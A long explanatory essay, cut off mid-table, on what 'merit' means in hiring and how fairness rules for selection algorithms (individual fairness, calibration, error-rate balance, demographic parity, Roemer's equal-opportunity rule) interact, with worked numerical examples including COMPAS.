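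Daryl should get the job if the choice depends on desert, but John should if it depends on output, and a model trained on widgets per hour would correctly predict that John will produce more. According to the encyclopedia, Daryl still has more merit, and anyone who prefers John should admit to choosing the man with less merit for the sake of results. On Durlauf's prospective definition, John would have more merit so long as output is the goal and the racism is taken as given. A defender of good results might also reject output as too narrow a goal, since hiring John lets the racists decide who can work there.

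When Durlauf and Mulligan discussed a similar case on *The Inequality Podcast*, Mulligan said that the employer should hire the best-qualified applicant, whatever the consequences. Durlauf suggested keeping merit tied to performance by defining the person who deserves the job as the one who would do it best among colleagues who behaved properly. A designer could in principle estimate this, but not from the factory's own records, because nobody there has worked under those conditions.

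The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin changed his mind about what counts as merit. In 1985 he wrote that if black skin helped a doctor do a particular medical job better, it was merit. By 2000 he had withdrawn this. He now said that people do not count height as a merit, though a tall student may contribute more on the basketball court, and that a black student may similarly, "for sadder reasons", be better able to contribute to a university's other goals. He still thought that race could bear on what a student would contribute, but he no longer called it merit.

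The change affects what a rejected applicant can be told. If whatever raises output is merit, the factory can tell Daryl that he was the weaker candidate. On Dworkin's later view, it has to admit that it passed over the better candidate and defend doing so. *Meritocracy as an End and as a Means* (Salonia, 2025) shows that every scheme that rewards merit to serve some other goal can be paired with one that rewards merit, suitably defined, for its own sake. A designer can therefore always make the two justifications agree by adjusting the definition of merit, but a definition stretched that far no longer protects Daryl.

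Philosophers use the term *reaction qualifications* for qualities that help someone do a job only because of how customers or colleagues respond to them. Most people would call a saleswoman's friendly manner a merit, but her race is not one, even if racist customers buy more from her because of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether beauty is a merit in someone who sells widgets, and whether being a woman is a merit in a gynaecologist whose patients would rather see a woman. It says that nobody yet has a satisfying account of which reaction qualifications count as merits.

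Merit, in Mulligan's sense, rules out many grounds for choosing people but doesn't fix how much weight the remaining ones should have. His example is hiring a professor, where research, teaching, winning grants and getting on with colleagues are all merits. A department that hired only for grant money would end up with bad teachers who made one another miserable, and Mulligan thinks this would be stupid but still meritocratic. Hiring by race or looks would not be meritocratic. He does allow adding points to black applicants' scores if assessors unconsciously mark them down, because that would restore the ranking by merit.

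### The footrace

Meritocrats often compare a just society to a footrace. President Lyndon Johnson may have been the first to do so, in a 1965 speech at Howard University. *Formal* equality of opportunity means that positions are open to all and go to people on their qualifications alone. Anyone may enter the race, and the medal goes to whoever finishes first, whatever their colour or family. *Fair* equality of opportunity means that people also had comparable chances to gain those qualifications, so the runners must start from the same line.

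Suppose one runner in a 100-metre race starts ten metres ahead and wins by two. The judge who names that runner the winner has fully respected formal equality, even though the runner in second place covered 98 metres in the time the winner took to cover 90.

The two justifications of merit differ over how much people's unequal starting points matter. Joseph (1980), in *Some Ways of Thinking about Equality of Opportunity*, observes that someone who cares only about efficiency might settle for formal equality of opportunity. If well-off families produce enough competent doctors, educating everyone else to the same level could cost more than it brings in. That is an empirical question, but on this view the children who miss out have no complaint of their own.

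Mulligan argues that people ought to get what they deserve, that nobody can deserve an economic reward unless opportunities were equal, and that society must therefore make them equal. On this view, a runner with a ten-metre head start does not deserve her medal, or at least has a much weaker claim to it. Critics often attack meritocracy as if it required only formal equality of opportunity, a system Mulligan says he would oppose as strongly as they do. His version calls for roughly equal schooling and health care for every child, and very high taxes on inheritance.

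Nobody knows how to give all children an exactly equal start. Some parents read to their children and others do not, and Joseph notes that removing every such difference might require abolishing the family. Meritocrats therefore usually aim to narrow the gaps in childhood and then let adults compete, which Brouwer calls a "starting-gate view".

Employers, however, must hire now from applicants whose schooling is long over, and Mulligan gives little guidance on how to do this. The Notre Dame reviewer raises the case of New Haven, Connecticut, where no black firefighter qualified for promotion after an exam. The city refused to accept the result and lost in the Supreme Court. If the black firefighters had worse opportunities, then on Mulligan's theory the high scorers did not fully deserve their promotions. But Mulligan also opposes affirmative action, and the reviewer finds no basis in his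 theory for deciding who should have been promoted instead. A further question is what employers owe to people held back by past discrimination.

### Objections to meritocracy

John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shaped most later work on the subject, thought that giving people equal starting points did not go far enough, because nobody earns the talents they are born with, any more than they earn their parents' money. He traced every basis for desert to one of these two kinds of luck and concluded that desert could not justify unequal rewards. In his view, talented people may earn more only under arrangements that benefit the worst-off.

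Mulligan replies that a person's natural talents are part of who she is, so what she does with them is her own achievement. This reply has some force, because if people had to deserve their talents before they could deserve anything for using them, no runner would deserve a medal, since runners don't choose their lungs. It is less clear that the reply justifies large differences in income. The Notre Dame reviewer adds that Mulligan exaggerates the dispute, because Rawls never held that talent should have no effect on what people get. Rawls called the natural distribution of talents "neither just nor unjust" and judged only what institutions do with it.

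The objection matters less for hiring than its fame suggests. Rawls himself thought a just society needs equal opportunity. Someone who accepts his whole argument can still want the hospital to appoint the best surgeon, while denying that she deserves ten times the porter's salary.

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, argues that meritocracy corrupts the common good and that a deepening divide between winners and losers has poisoned politics (Sandel, 2021). A poor man in an aristocracy could blame his birth, but where everyone believes that the competition is fair, the winners think they owe their success to themselves and the losers have to conclude that they were not good enough. According to Brouwer, Sandel suggests that this humiliation helps explain the rise of populism. Young made a similar point in 2001, when he wrote that it is hard to be judged as having no merit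 in a society that makes so much of it.

Mulligan thinks the opposite is true. People who lose a job to a better candidate may be sad, he says, but they have less to resent than people who lose it to the owner's nephew. He also sees nothing degrading in modest work that suits the person doing it. He believes that today's contemptuous winners mostly succeeded through family and connections, while the truly meritorious are humble, and he gives General George Marshall as an example. Durlauf adds that Europe's aristocracies also showed contempt.

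One admirable general is weak evidence, and Mulligan risks making his claim true by definition if he counts contempt as a sign that someone lacked merit. The comparison with the nephew is better, but it concerns resentment towards the system, whereas Sandel is describing shame, which a fair procedure could easily make worse. A stronger reply, based on Aristotle's flutes, is that merit is always merit *for* something, so someone who learns they would make a poor claims handler has learned nothing about their worth in general. That reply works only if people have different ways to succeed, and it would be little comfort to someone who received the same low score everywhere.

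Daniel Markovits, a law professor at Yale, argues that meritocracy defeats itself. He thinks the rich succeed mostly by being good at their jobs, whereas many critics say they have rigged the contest. The slides for LSE's *The Meritocracy Trap* (2019) attribute rising inequality mainly to a shift of income from workers with middling skills to workers with exceptional ones. In The Nation's *The Meritocracy Is Making Us Miserable*, he says that elites work hard and provide value to their companies, though not to society, and that the problem is the concentration of skill and training in too few people. Elite parents then spend heavily on their children's education, and the children really do become the best-qualified applicants, so a fair selection process would still choose them. Markovits argues that elites suffer too, because they must compete from childhood to retirement.

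Mulligan replies that today's elites do not have that much merit, because he thinks much of their income is *economic rent*, meaning payment that does not reflect any contribution, such as the extra money executives receive by influencing their own pay. He also argues that a society where successful parents can buy their children advantages lacks equal opportunity, and so was never a meritocracy. He cites a measure of how closely people's incomes follow their parents', on which 0 means that parents' incomes have no effect on their children's and 1 means that they fully determine them. The average estimate for the United States is about 0.6, compared with 0.2 for Canada, Finland and Denmark.

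Those figures show that parents in some rich countries pass on advantage much less than in others, which counts against any claim that the decline Markovits describes is inevitable. They do not show that American elites lack skill, since a country whose rich parents trained their children superbly would also score high. Inheritance tax, which Mulligan stresses most, would miss much of what worries Markovits, because parents pay for tutors and schools while they are alive. The equal education Mulligan demands would address more of that worry, but only if it stopped parents from buying more. *How Meritocracy Became Self-Defeating* (2026) accepts that the ideals behind meritocracy are worthy but concludes that meritocracy undermines itself. Both sides could agree that a selector who judges present skill accurately will keep choosing the children of the skilled, and disagree only about whether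 to call the result a meritocracy.

### What a designer has to settle

An employer who asks for a system that selects "on merit" has not yet named a target variable. The employer and the designer still have to decide three things:

1. **Which quality counts.** It could be *ability*, what a person can do now, which a practical test can measure fairly directly. It could be *effort*, as in half of Young's formula, but the economist Friedrich Hayek objected that society wants people to be as useful as possible with as little pain and sacrifice as possible. A firm that rewarded effort would favour the applicant who struggles all morning with a file that a colleague clears in ten minutes. *Contribution* is what a person adds to some result, so the employer has to say which result, and whether to count losses that other people's prejudice causes, as at Daryl's factory. *Potential* is what someone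 could do after training or in a better setting, and to estimate it the designer needs evidence about situations the applicant has not yet been in.

2. **For which position.** The merits of a claims handler differ from those of the manager she might become, and a firm that promotes from within may care about both. Most positions call for several merits, like the professor's, so somebody also has to decide how much teaching is worth in grant money.

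3. **From what starting point.** If the insurance firm compares applicants as they stand today, Ruth's evening classes count for exactly what she learned in them. If it allows for the chances that each applicant had, the same qualification counts for more. The firm then has to say how much more, and to ask applicants about their schooling and families, which a plain test of skill would never require.

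## Can one decision rule be both meritocratic and fair to groups?

Suppose the insurance firm has decided what merit is in a claims handler, and a system has estimated it for each of the 50 applicants. The firm still needs a rule for turning the estimates into offers. It could make offers in order of estimated merit, but the estimates are uncertain and the ranking may heavily favour one group over another. An applicant can complain that someone no better than her got the job, and a group can complain that the firm rarely hires its members or makes more mistakes about them. Computer scientists have written rules to meet each complaint, precisely enough to prove which rules a firm can follow at the same time.

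### Comparing individuals

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned "treat like cases alike" into a formula. For every two people x and y, somebody supplies a distance d(x, y), which runs from 0 if they are alike for the purpose at hand to 1 if they are completely different. The system gives each person a chance of selection, M. For a yes-or-no decision, the rule is:

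|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Two people's chances may differ by no more than the distance between them. If Ruth has a 70 per cent chance of an interview and another applicant is 0.1 away from her, his chance must lie between 60 and 80 per cent. The rule uses chances because a fixed cut-off always separates some people who are nearly identical. If the firm draws lots among applicants near the cut-off, their chances can fall gradually.

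A firm satisfies the rule if it gives everyone the same chance, and it can also satisfy it while preferring the worst applicants. Dwork and colleagues allow this deliberately. Two lenders can use the same measure of creditworthiness even if one wants customers with good credit and the other wants customers with poor credit. The rule therefore requires consistency, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links to Aristotle, but it does not require firms to prefer better applicants. It also places little constraint on how firms treat people who differ greatly on the measure.

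The hard part is deciding how to measure the distance between applicants. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) asks how far apart two applicants are if both have a year's experience but one has a bachelor's degree and the other a master's. Fifty applicants make 1,225 pairs, and someone has to set a distance for each. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposes asking a panel of experts about a small sample of pairs. This gives a weaker guarantee, because no sample can ensure that the rule holds for every pair. The experts would still have to say how close Ruth is to a graduate with an unbroken career, which is what she and the firm disagree about.

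Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, do without an outside measure. (Matthew Joseph, a computer scientist, is not the Joseph who wrote about equality of opportunity in 1980.) They equate merit with the expected payoff to the decision-maker, such as the probability that a borrower repays. Their rule is that a system may give one person a better chance than another only if that person's merit really is higher. The system doesn't know anyone's merit at the start and learns by choosing people and seeing how they turn out, so for each candidate it keeps a range that very probably contains the true value. Take three candidates for one job:

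| Candidate | Estimated merit | Chance of the job |
|---|---|---|
| Priya | 0.55–0.75 | 50% |
| Tom | 0.50–0.60 | 50% |
| Lena | 0.30–0.45 | 0% |

Priya's and Tom's ranges overlap between 0.55 and 0.60. Tom may therefore be at least as good as Priya, so the system must give them equal chances. Lena gets no chance because the top of her range is below the bottom of Tom's.

Overlaps can also form a chain. If Lena's range were 0.40–0.52, it would overlap with Tom's but not with Priya's. The system could then confidently rank Priya above Lena, yet it would have to give all three a one-in-three chance. Tom may be as good as Priya, so she can't have a better chance than Tom, and Lena may be as good as Tom, so he can't have a better chance than Lena.

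An employer who knew everyone's merit would lose nothing by following this rule, because they would want the best person anyway, but the rule can slow a system that is still learning who is best. Joseph and colleagues proved that with k types of applicant, a system that follows the rule can need on the order of k³ decisions before its average loss starts to shrink, whereas an unrestricted system needs on the order of k. For ten types, that is roughly 1,000 decisions instead of 10, ignoring constants. If loan repayment depends on an unknown list of conditions, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default, the number of decisions needed can grow exponentially with the number of facts on the form. A later paper, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016), extends the method to an employer who draws on one mixed pool and hires one, several or all of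 the qualified applicants.

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, argue that a person's chance of a place should match the probability that the person is among the best. Suppose weak evidence gives Priya a 60 per cent probability of being the better of two candidates and Tom 40 per cent. An ordinary ranking would always put Priya first, so over 100 such vacancies, people in her position would get every job, even though people in Tom's position would be the better candidates for about 40 of them. Singh and colleagues would instead have the firm hold a lottery with 60 tickets for Priya and 40 for Tom.

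Always choosing Priya gets the firm the better candidate 60 per cent of the time, while the lottery does so only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues therefore allow a compromise, in which each person must receive at least a fraction φ of their chance under the lottery. If φ is 0.5, Priya must have at least a 30 per cent chance and Tom at least 20 per cent. The firm can then give Priya an 80 per cent chance, which gets it the better candidate 56 per cent of the time.

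Singh and colleagues defend drawing lots for jobs, which may seem frivolous, by pointing out that an employer who prefers a grade average of 3.91 to one of 3.90 is also choosing more or less at random, though by a rule that is easy to justify. They concede that a coin toss between equals is fair before the toss but not after it, when only one of them has the job. Repeated draws even out the outcomes, but a particular job usually comes up once, and nobody can tell from a single draw whether the firm really drew lots.

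In a test of the idea on film recommendations, ranking 40 films at a time, full fairness lowered a standard score for ranking quality by less than one percentage point. This result is encouraging for shopping and search, but it is weaker evidence about hiring, where a firm fills one post and must work with whoever it hires.

The rule also ignores how much better one person is than another. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a job site has identified a good candidate from the majority group. One candidate from a minority group is known to be very slightly better and the rest of that group useless, but the site can't tell which is which. Since the majority candidate is certainly not the best, the rule gives him no chance of being recommended and divides the chances equally among the minority candidates. If there are ten of them, the site recommends a useless person nine times out of ten.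 Singh and colleagues point out that the rule would give the site's operator a strong incentive to learn more about minority candidates, whereas an operator free to pick the safe choice would have almost none. That is a real advantage over the long run, though an employer might reply that it needs someone who can do the job now.

### Comparing groups

None of these rules requires equal results for different groups. Joseph and colleagues say that if one population is less creditworthy on average, a lender may give it fewer loans, as long as the lender never passes over a member of that population for someone less creditworthy. Rules about groups compare group averages rather than individuals.

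The three best-known standards of group fairness set different requirements. *Calibration* means that people given the same score have the predicted trait equally often, whatever their group. If 70 per cent of the men with a score of 7 repay their loans, so should 70 per cent of the women with that score. *Error-rate balance*, also called equalized odds, means that the system makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in every group. A false positive is a person wrongly predicted to have the trait, and a false negative is a person wrongly predicted to lack it. *Demographic parity* means that the system selects the same share of each group.

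The difference between calibration and error-rate balance became famous through COMPAS, software that predicts whether people will reoffend. Many US states and localities use it to inform bail, sentencing and parole, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It works from answers to a questionnaire and does not use race. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and more often mislabelled white defendants as low risk. The software's defenders replied that a black and a white defendant with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

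Both statements were true, but the two sides disagreed about which cases were alike. ProPublica looked at people who did not reoffend and measured how often the software had flagged them, while the defenders looked at people with a given score and measured how often they reoffended.

Computer scientists soon proved that the two standards conflict. The yes-or-no version of the proof needs only four quantities:

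- p is the base rate, the share of the group that has the trait.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people *with* the trait whom the system selects.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people *selected* who have the trait.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people *without* the trait whom the system selects.

In a group of N people, pN have the trait, and the system selects TPR × pN of them. These are its correct selections. For every correct selection it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 0.8, for instance, it makes one wrong selection for every four correct ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong selections, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who lack the trait gives the false positive rate:

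FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose that half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified for a job, and that PPV and TPR are both 0.8 in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
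| Unqualified but selected | 10 | 4 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified (PPV) | 80% | 80% |
| Share of the qualified who are selected (TPR) | 80% | 80% |
| Share of the unqualified who are selected (FPR) | 20% | 5% |
| Share of all applicants who are selected | 50% | 20% |

An unqualified applicant from A is four times as likely to be selected as an unqualified applicant from B. (The false positive rate divides the wrong selections by everyone who lacks the trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry divides them by everyone predicted to have it, which would give 20 per cent in both groups and make the conflict disappear.)

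The firm can improve one figure only by making another worse. To raise B's false positive rate to 20 per cent while still selecting 16 qualified people, it would have to select 16 unqualified people too. Only half of the people it selected from B would then be qualified, compared with 80 per cent of those from A. To reach demographic parity by selecting 50 people from B, it would have to select at least 30 unqualified people, because B has only 20 qualified people.

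The formula also shows that all the figures can match if the base rates are equal or if prediction is perfect. Perfect prediction makes PPV 1 and eliminates false positives in both groups. Kleinberg and two co-authors proved a similar result for systems that give graded risk scores, and Alexandra Chouldechova proved one independently. Perfect prediction would still not produce demographic parity, because the system would select half of A and a fifth of B, the proportions who are qualified.

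Who suffers from the imbalance depends on what is being decided. In the hiring example, qualified people do equally well in both groups, and only unqualified members of A gain from the higher false positive rate. A meritocrat might consider that a minor flaw. If the same table described a court that jails people it expects to reoffend, a harmless person from A would be four times as likely to go to jail as a harmless person from B. Similarly, according to the encyclopedia, extra false positives among black defendants look unfair if a high score leads to prison, but not if it leads to helpful services.

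### Equal scores or equal errors?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that calibration within groups is the only one of these statistical standards that fairness requires. Without it, he says, the same score would support different conclusions about people in different groups. To argue against the other standards, he imagines people in two rooms, each carrying a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A system reads the labels and predicts heads for any coin with a chance above 50 per cent. Its predictions are as accurate as possible and don't depend on which room a person is in.

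A system that treats everyone alike can still have different error rates for different groups. Suppose every coin has either an 80 or a 20 per cent chance of heads, and the system predicts heads only for the 80 per cent coins. Room A has 50 coins of each kind, while room B has 20 of the 80 per cent coins and 80 of the others. On average, 50 coins in room A land heads and the system misses 10 of them, while in room B 32 land heads and it misses 16. The false negative rate is therefore 20 per cent in room A and 50 per cent in room B. Since the system applies the same rule to every coin, it is hard to see how this difference wrongs anyone.

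The example is a good reason to doubt that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. It is less convincing about real groups, because the coins come with true labels and people do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several critics, including Grant and Hu. Grant points out that someone from a poor neighbourhood who would repay a loan may have no way to show it, because disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. Hu objects to the claim that a calibrated score means the same thing for everybody. Unless the system is perfectly accurate, a score calibrated for men and women may not be calibrated for young and old, or for every other group the same people belong to.

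Calibration also permits some crude practices. If a fifth of group B would repay a loan, a lender who gives every member a score of 20 per cent, without looking at their applications, is perfectly calibrated for B. The lender would refuse all of them, including the best applicants. Hedden can accept this, since he says only that calibration is necessary for fairness. But a calibrated system may still ignore differences in merit within a group.

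People who look at error rates usually care about how much harm mistakes do and who suffers it. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that the balance between false positives and false negatives reflects a judgement about which mistake is worse, for example jailing a harmless person or releasing a dangerous one. A court should make that judgement the same way for black and white defendants, so a different ratio in each group is a reason for suspicion. She doesn't call it proof, because the ratio also depends on the base rate. Babic and Johnson King likewise treat unequal ratios as preliminary evidence that a decision-maker cares less about one group.

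The two numerical examples support Hellman's caution. In the hiring table, the system makes as many false positives as false negatives in each group (10 of each in A, 4 of each in B), so the ratio doesn't indicate a problem, even though the false positive rates differ fourfold. In the room with fewer good coins, the system makes 4 false positives and 16 false negatives, so the ratio indicates a possible problem, even though the system uses the same cut-off for everyone.

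Long proposes different cut-offs where a mistake harms one group more than another, as when the same bail is a heavier burden on a poorer defendant. Lazar and Stone call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its owner could improve it without unreasonably harming predictions for others. Improving the model in this way fits well with merit, because a more accurate model identifies more of the qualified people whom the old one missed.

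The real conflict between merit and fairness to groups arises when the firm uses different cut-offs for the two groups. If the scores are accurate and the firm sets a lower cut-off for B, it will sometimes hire someone from B whose estimated merit is lower than that of someone it rejected from A. Once the system is confident of the difference, that breaks the rule of Joseph and colleagues. Calibration constrains only the forecast, so the firm can still hire whoever scores highest, but equalising errors or selection rates may require it to hire someone else.

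The theorem shows less than its fame suggests. Green and Hu complain that people who take a conflict between statistics to mean that fairness is impossible are "mistaking the map for the territory". Nobody has shown that fairness requires all of these standards. If Hedden is right, it requires only one, which a system can meet, so the theorem is no cause for concern.

### The case for and against equal selection rates

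Demographic parity ignores qualifications, so it is the furthest of the three standards from merit. Dwork and colleagues describe how a firm can achieve it and still treat people badly. Suppose the most talented students in one culture go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in another culture the pattern is reversed. A recruiter who wants talent and knows only the second culture will look for finance graduates everywhere. He may choose the right number of people from the first culture but consistently choose the wrong ones. A more cynical firm might deliberately pick weak members of a group so it can later argue that hiring from that group is a waste of time. Something similar can happen when auditors count how many minority candidates a firm interviews but don't check whether it interviewed the best ones.

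Dwork and colleagues think parity can still be needed under their own rule, which requires similar people to be treated similarly. In a population of 1,000 people, 100 of whom belong to a minority, a fair measure of creditworthiness might put 90 members of the minority and 90 of the majority in a low-credit category, and everyone else in a high-credit one. The rule allows a lender to treat the two categories differently, because the people in them differ greatly in creditworthiness. But if the lender shows the low-credit category an insulting advertisement instead of a reasonable one, it drives away 90 per cent of the minority and only 10 per cent of the majority.

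They also worked out how far their rule can depart from parity. If members of one group are matched with members of the other so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible, that average is the largest gap in selection rates the rule allows. If it is 0.05, a firm that treats similar people similarly will come within five percentage points of parity. If it is 0.4, the rule permits a gap of 40 points, and a firm that wants parity has to treat some similar people from different groups differently.

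Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) show in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* that choosing a group standard requires moral choices about how to measure the benefit or harm of a decision, which groups to compare, which people have an equal claim, and what pattern of benefits is just. Demographic parity implies that everyone in the pool has an equal claim to be selected, while requiring only equal true positive rates implies that only qualified people have a claim. A meritocrat will prefer equal true positive rates for a job, but a lottery for places at a popular primary school might well follow demographic parity.

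The usual standards all demand equality, but a firm can achieve equality by making one group worse off without helping another. In the hiring table, the firm could reach parity by selecting 20 people from A instead of 50, without hiring anyone extra from B. Thirty fewer people would get jobs. Philosophers call the objection to this kind of equality the levelling-down objection. Baumann and colleagues describe alternatives that avoid it, such as choosing the rule that most benefits the worst-off group, or making sure that every group reaches an acceptable minimum. They also stress that the same decision can be worth different amounts to different people. For example, approving a loan counts as a positive decision, but it can badly harm a borrower who cannot repay it.

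### Roemer's proposal

The economist John Roemer offers a way to justify equal selection rates on the basis of merit. He holds that people may gain or lose from their own effort, but not from circumstances they did not choose, such as their parents' wealth. Nobody can observe effort directly, and circumstances affect it. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) gives the example of a child from a circus family who has a talent for acrobatics. Her family encourages her, so she practises harder, which leads them to encourage her more, and no calculation could separate how much of her skill comes from effort and how much from circumstances.

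Roemer's answer is to compare people only with others whose circumstances were similar. Suppose a college has four places and 20 applicants, ten from well-funded schools and ten from poorly funded ones. These are the best four test scores from each:

| Rank among applicants from similar schools | Well-funded schools | Poorly funded schools |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 90 | 74 |
| 2nd | 86 | 68 |
| 3rd | 84 | 64 |
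| 4th | 82 | 61 |

Ranking all the students together gives all four places to the well-funded schools. Roemer's rule takes the top fifth from each kind of school, so the students who scored 90, 86, 74 and 68 get in. The student who scored 74 gets in ahead of the one who scored 84 because they did better than nine out of ten people with the same kind of schooling, compared with seven out of ten for the student who scored 84.

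Selecting the top fifth of each column produces demographic parity between the two kinds of school. The equal selection rates follow from a theory about merit, but that theory assumes the two columns would look alike if everyone had gone to the same kind of school. If one group really had more talent or effort, the rule would hide that difference too.

A Texas law works in much the same way. As *Relative notions of fairness* explains, it guarantees a place at a state-funded university to students who finish in the top ten per cent of their high school class. Each student competes with classmates who had the same teachers and facilities. The law fits Roemer's idea only loosely, since two students at one school may have very different home lives.

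Roemer's rule gives no way to choose between tied applicants, a problem Arif Khan and colleagues compare to choosing between apples and oranges. If the college had only three places, it would admit the students with 90 and 74, and those with 86 and 68 would tie for the third. Somebody must also decide which circumstances count. Ruth might ask the insurance firm to compare her with applicants who also looked after a parent. She could then add that she studied in the evenings and lived an hour from the college. Each addition makes the comparison fairer in one way but shrinks the group, until she ranks first because she is its only member.

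Employers have a more practical objection. A bank, for example, needs borrowers who will repay, and it gains nothing by lending to people who would have repaid only if their lives had gone better. Roemer himself describes the disagreement as one about "when the competition starts". Seventeen-year-olds did not choose their schools, so a university has good reason to discount the advantages that schools confer. Part of its job is also to teach people what they missed. When someone applies for a senior post after 20 years in a profession, an employer can more plausibly treat the applicant's record as her own. *Relative notions of fairness* adds that people may still disagree about whether those 20 years were a fair contest.

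For jobs in between, Arif Khan and colleagues suggest that a law firm might set the minimum qualifications it needs and choose by lottery among everyone who meets them. The lottery ignores finer differences in merit above that minimum. The firm loses little if training on the job will soon erase those differences, but a lot if they last.

Dwork and colleagues used mathematics to reach a rule close to Roemer's. One of their proposals for "fair affirmative action" changes the distances between members of different groups, so that the strongest members of one group count as similar to the strongest members of the other, whatever their raw scores. This improves on a bare quota because people within a group keep their old distances from one another, so the firm can't meet its target by choosing weak members of the group.

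Arif Khan and colleagues similarly interpret the impossibility theorems as a conflict between formal equality of opportunity and views that correct for how people got their qualifications. This interpretation fits the conflict between calibration and demographic parity, but it fits COMPAS less well because error-rate balance takes what people went on to do as given, without correcting for why they did it.

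### What parity costs in merit

Kleine Buening, Segal and colleagues (2022), in *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection*, tried to measure the conflict between meritocracy and group fairness when an institution chooses many people at once. Merit is harder to define then because a person's contribution may depend on who else is chosen. In one example, an engineering team of Alice and Bob produces 2 units of value, Alice and Carlos produce 1, Carlos and David produce 1, and every other selection produces nothing. David therefore adds value only when Carlos is also selected.

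They therefore define a person's merit as how much adding that person would raise the group's expected value, averaged over the groups the institution is likely to choose. A selection rule departs from merit if it gives one person a better chance than another even though swapping the two would improve the result.

The researchers applied this to admissions for a five-year master's programme at a Norwegian university. They used real application and exam records from 2017 to 2020 to build a simulator that generated applicants and their later exam results. A model learned from 5,000 simulated past students and then chose among 200 new applicants, aiming for good results across three compulsory courses, with a small penalty for each applicant admitted. Without a limit on group differences, the most flexible version of the system chose almost entirely on merit. The researchers then required that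 men's and women's chances of admission differ by no more than ten percentage points. Expected results got worse under every method except choosing at random, and the departures from merit increased.

A loss of merit under parity is unsurprising, because limiting a system's choices cannot improve on the best choice it already had. The size of the loss depends on how much the groups' predicted results differ, so one simulated programme is weak evidence about others. The system also departed heavily from merit without any parity requirement when the researchers made it apply a single formula based on school grades to everyone. Universities accept that loss to have a rule that applicants can understand, so a loss of merit alone is not a decisive objection to parity.

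The college with four places cannot tell how much merit it loses through parity unless it knows how accurately the test measures ability. Ranking everyone together admits students with an average score of 85.5, and Roemer's rule admits students with an average of 79.5. If the test measures ability equally well in both kinds of school, parity lowers the average ability of entrants by six points. If it understates the ability of students from poorly funded schools by 12 points, both rules admit equally able students on average. If it understates their ability by more than that, the single ranking is less meritocratic than Roemer's rule.

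## What happens when merit is measured badly?

Most decision-makers don't know how accurately their records measure merit. An employer wants people who will do the job well, but its files contain grades, years of experience and supervisors' ratings, any of which can be misleading.

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the *construct space*, which contains the qualities a decision-maker would use if anyone could see them, from the *observed space*, which contains what has been recorded. A college may want students with grit but have only a score from a questionnaire about grit. An employer who wants to know how well applicants understand the job looks at their years in similar posts. A parole board that wants to know how likely a prisoner is to commit crime may have a family history of crime, which is information about the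 prisoner's relatives.

Some errors in the records are random, but others shift whole groups relative to one another. Friedler and colleagues call this second kind *structural bias*. They cite research finding that some verbal questions on the SAT, a US college entrance test, worked differently for African-American students, so the scores may not measure ability in the same way for them as for other students.

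### Two assumptions about the records

Since nobody can observe the construct space, anyone who builds a decision system has to assume something about it. One assumption, which Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get", is that the records are faithful. For any two people:

|true distance − recorded distance| ≤ ε

Here ε is a small number. If ε is 0.01 and two applicants' true abilities differ by 0.30, their records must differ by between 0.29 and 0.31.

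The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have almost the same distribution of ability, so any large difference between their records must come from distortion. Some people accept a moral version, close to Roemer's view, that a selector should treat the groups as equal even if their abilities differ today, because circumstances caused the difference.

Which rules make sense depends on which assumption is true. If the records are accurate, a firm that treats similar records alike will also treat similar people alike. If the groups are equal and the records are distorted, equal selection rates prevent the distortion from affecting one group more than another. But if the records are distorted, treating similar records alike will penalise able people whose records understate their ability. If one group really does perform better, equal selection rates will penalise that group,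 because some of its members will lose out to less able people. Two people who disagree about demographic parity may therefore share the same ideal of merit and disagree only about how far to trust the records.

*Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) describes these assumptions as opposite extremes, and the truth may lie between them. Suppose group A's average rating is 5 points higher than group B's. Then:

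recorded gap = true gap + distortion

The 5 points could be all true gap or all distortion. They could also be a true gap of 2 and a distortion of 3, or even a true gap of 8 that supervisors have reduced by favouring B. A million more ratings would measure the 5 more precisely without showing how to divide it. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus argue more generally that many causal explanations can fit the same data set, so researchers also need experiments, expert knowledge and openly stated assumptions. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint their article in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a course reader.

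Other kinds of evidence can help. A correspondence study can show that employers respond to names, and a firm can ask someone to re-mark a sample of work without knowing who did it. If the 5-point gap shrinks to 1 under blind marking, the supervisors probably caused most of it. The remaining point could still reflect ability or a distortion in the work itself, such as supervisors giving B the harder files.

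### A perfect model of unfair ratings

Suppose applicants for a job as a claims handler belong to two groups of equal size, A and B. In each group, true performance is spread evenly from 60 to 80, with an average of 70. Supervisors rate members of A accurately but rate every member of B five points too low. The firm trains a system on past ratings and hires anyone whose predicted rating is at least 68. Assume the best case, in which the system predicts each person's future rating exactly.

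| | Group A | Group B |
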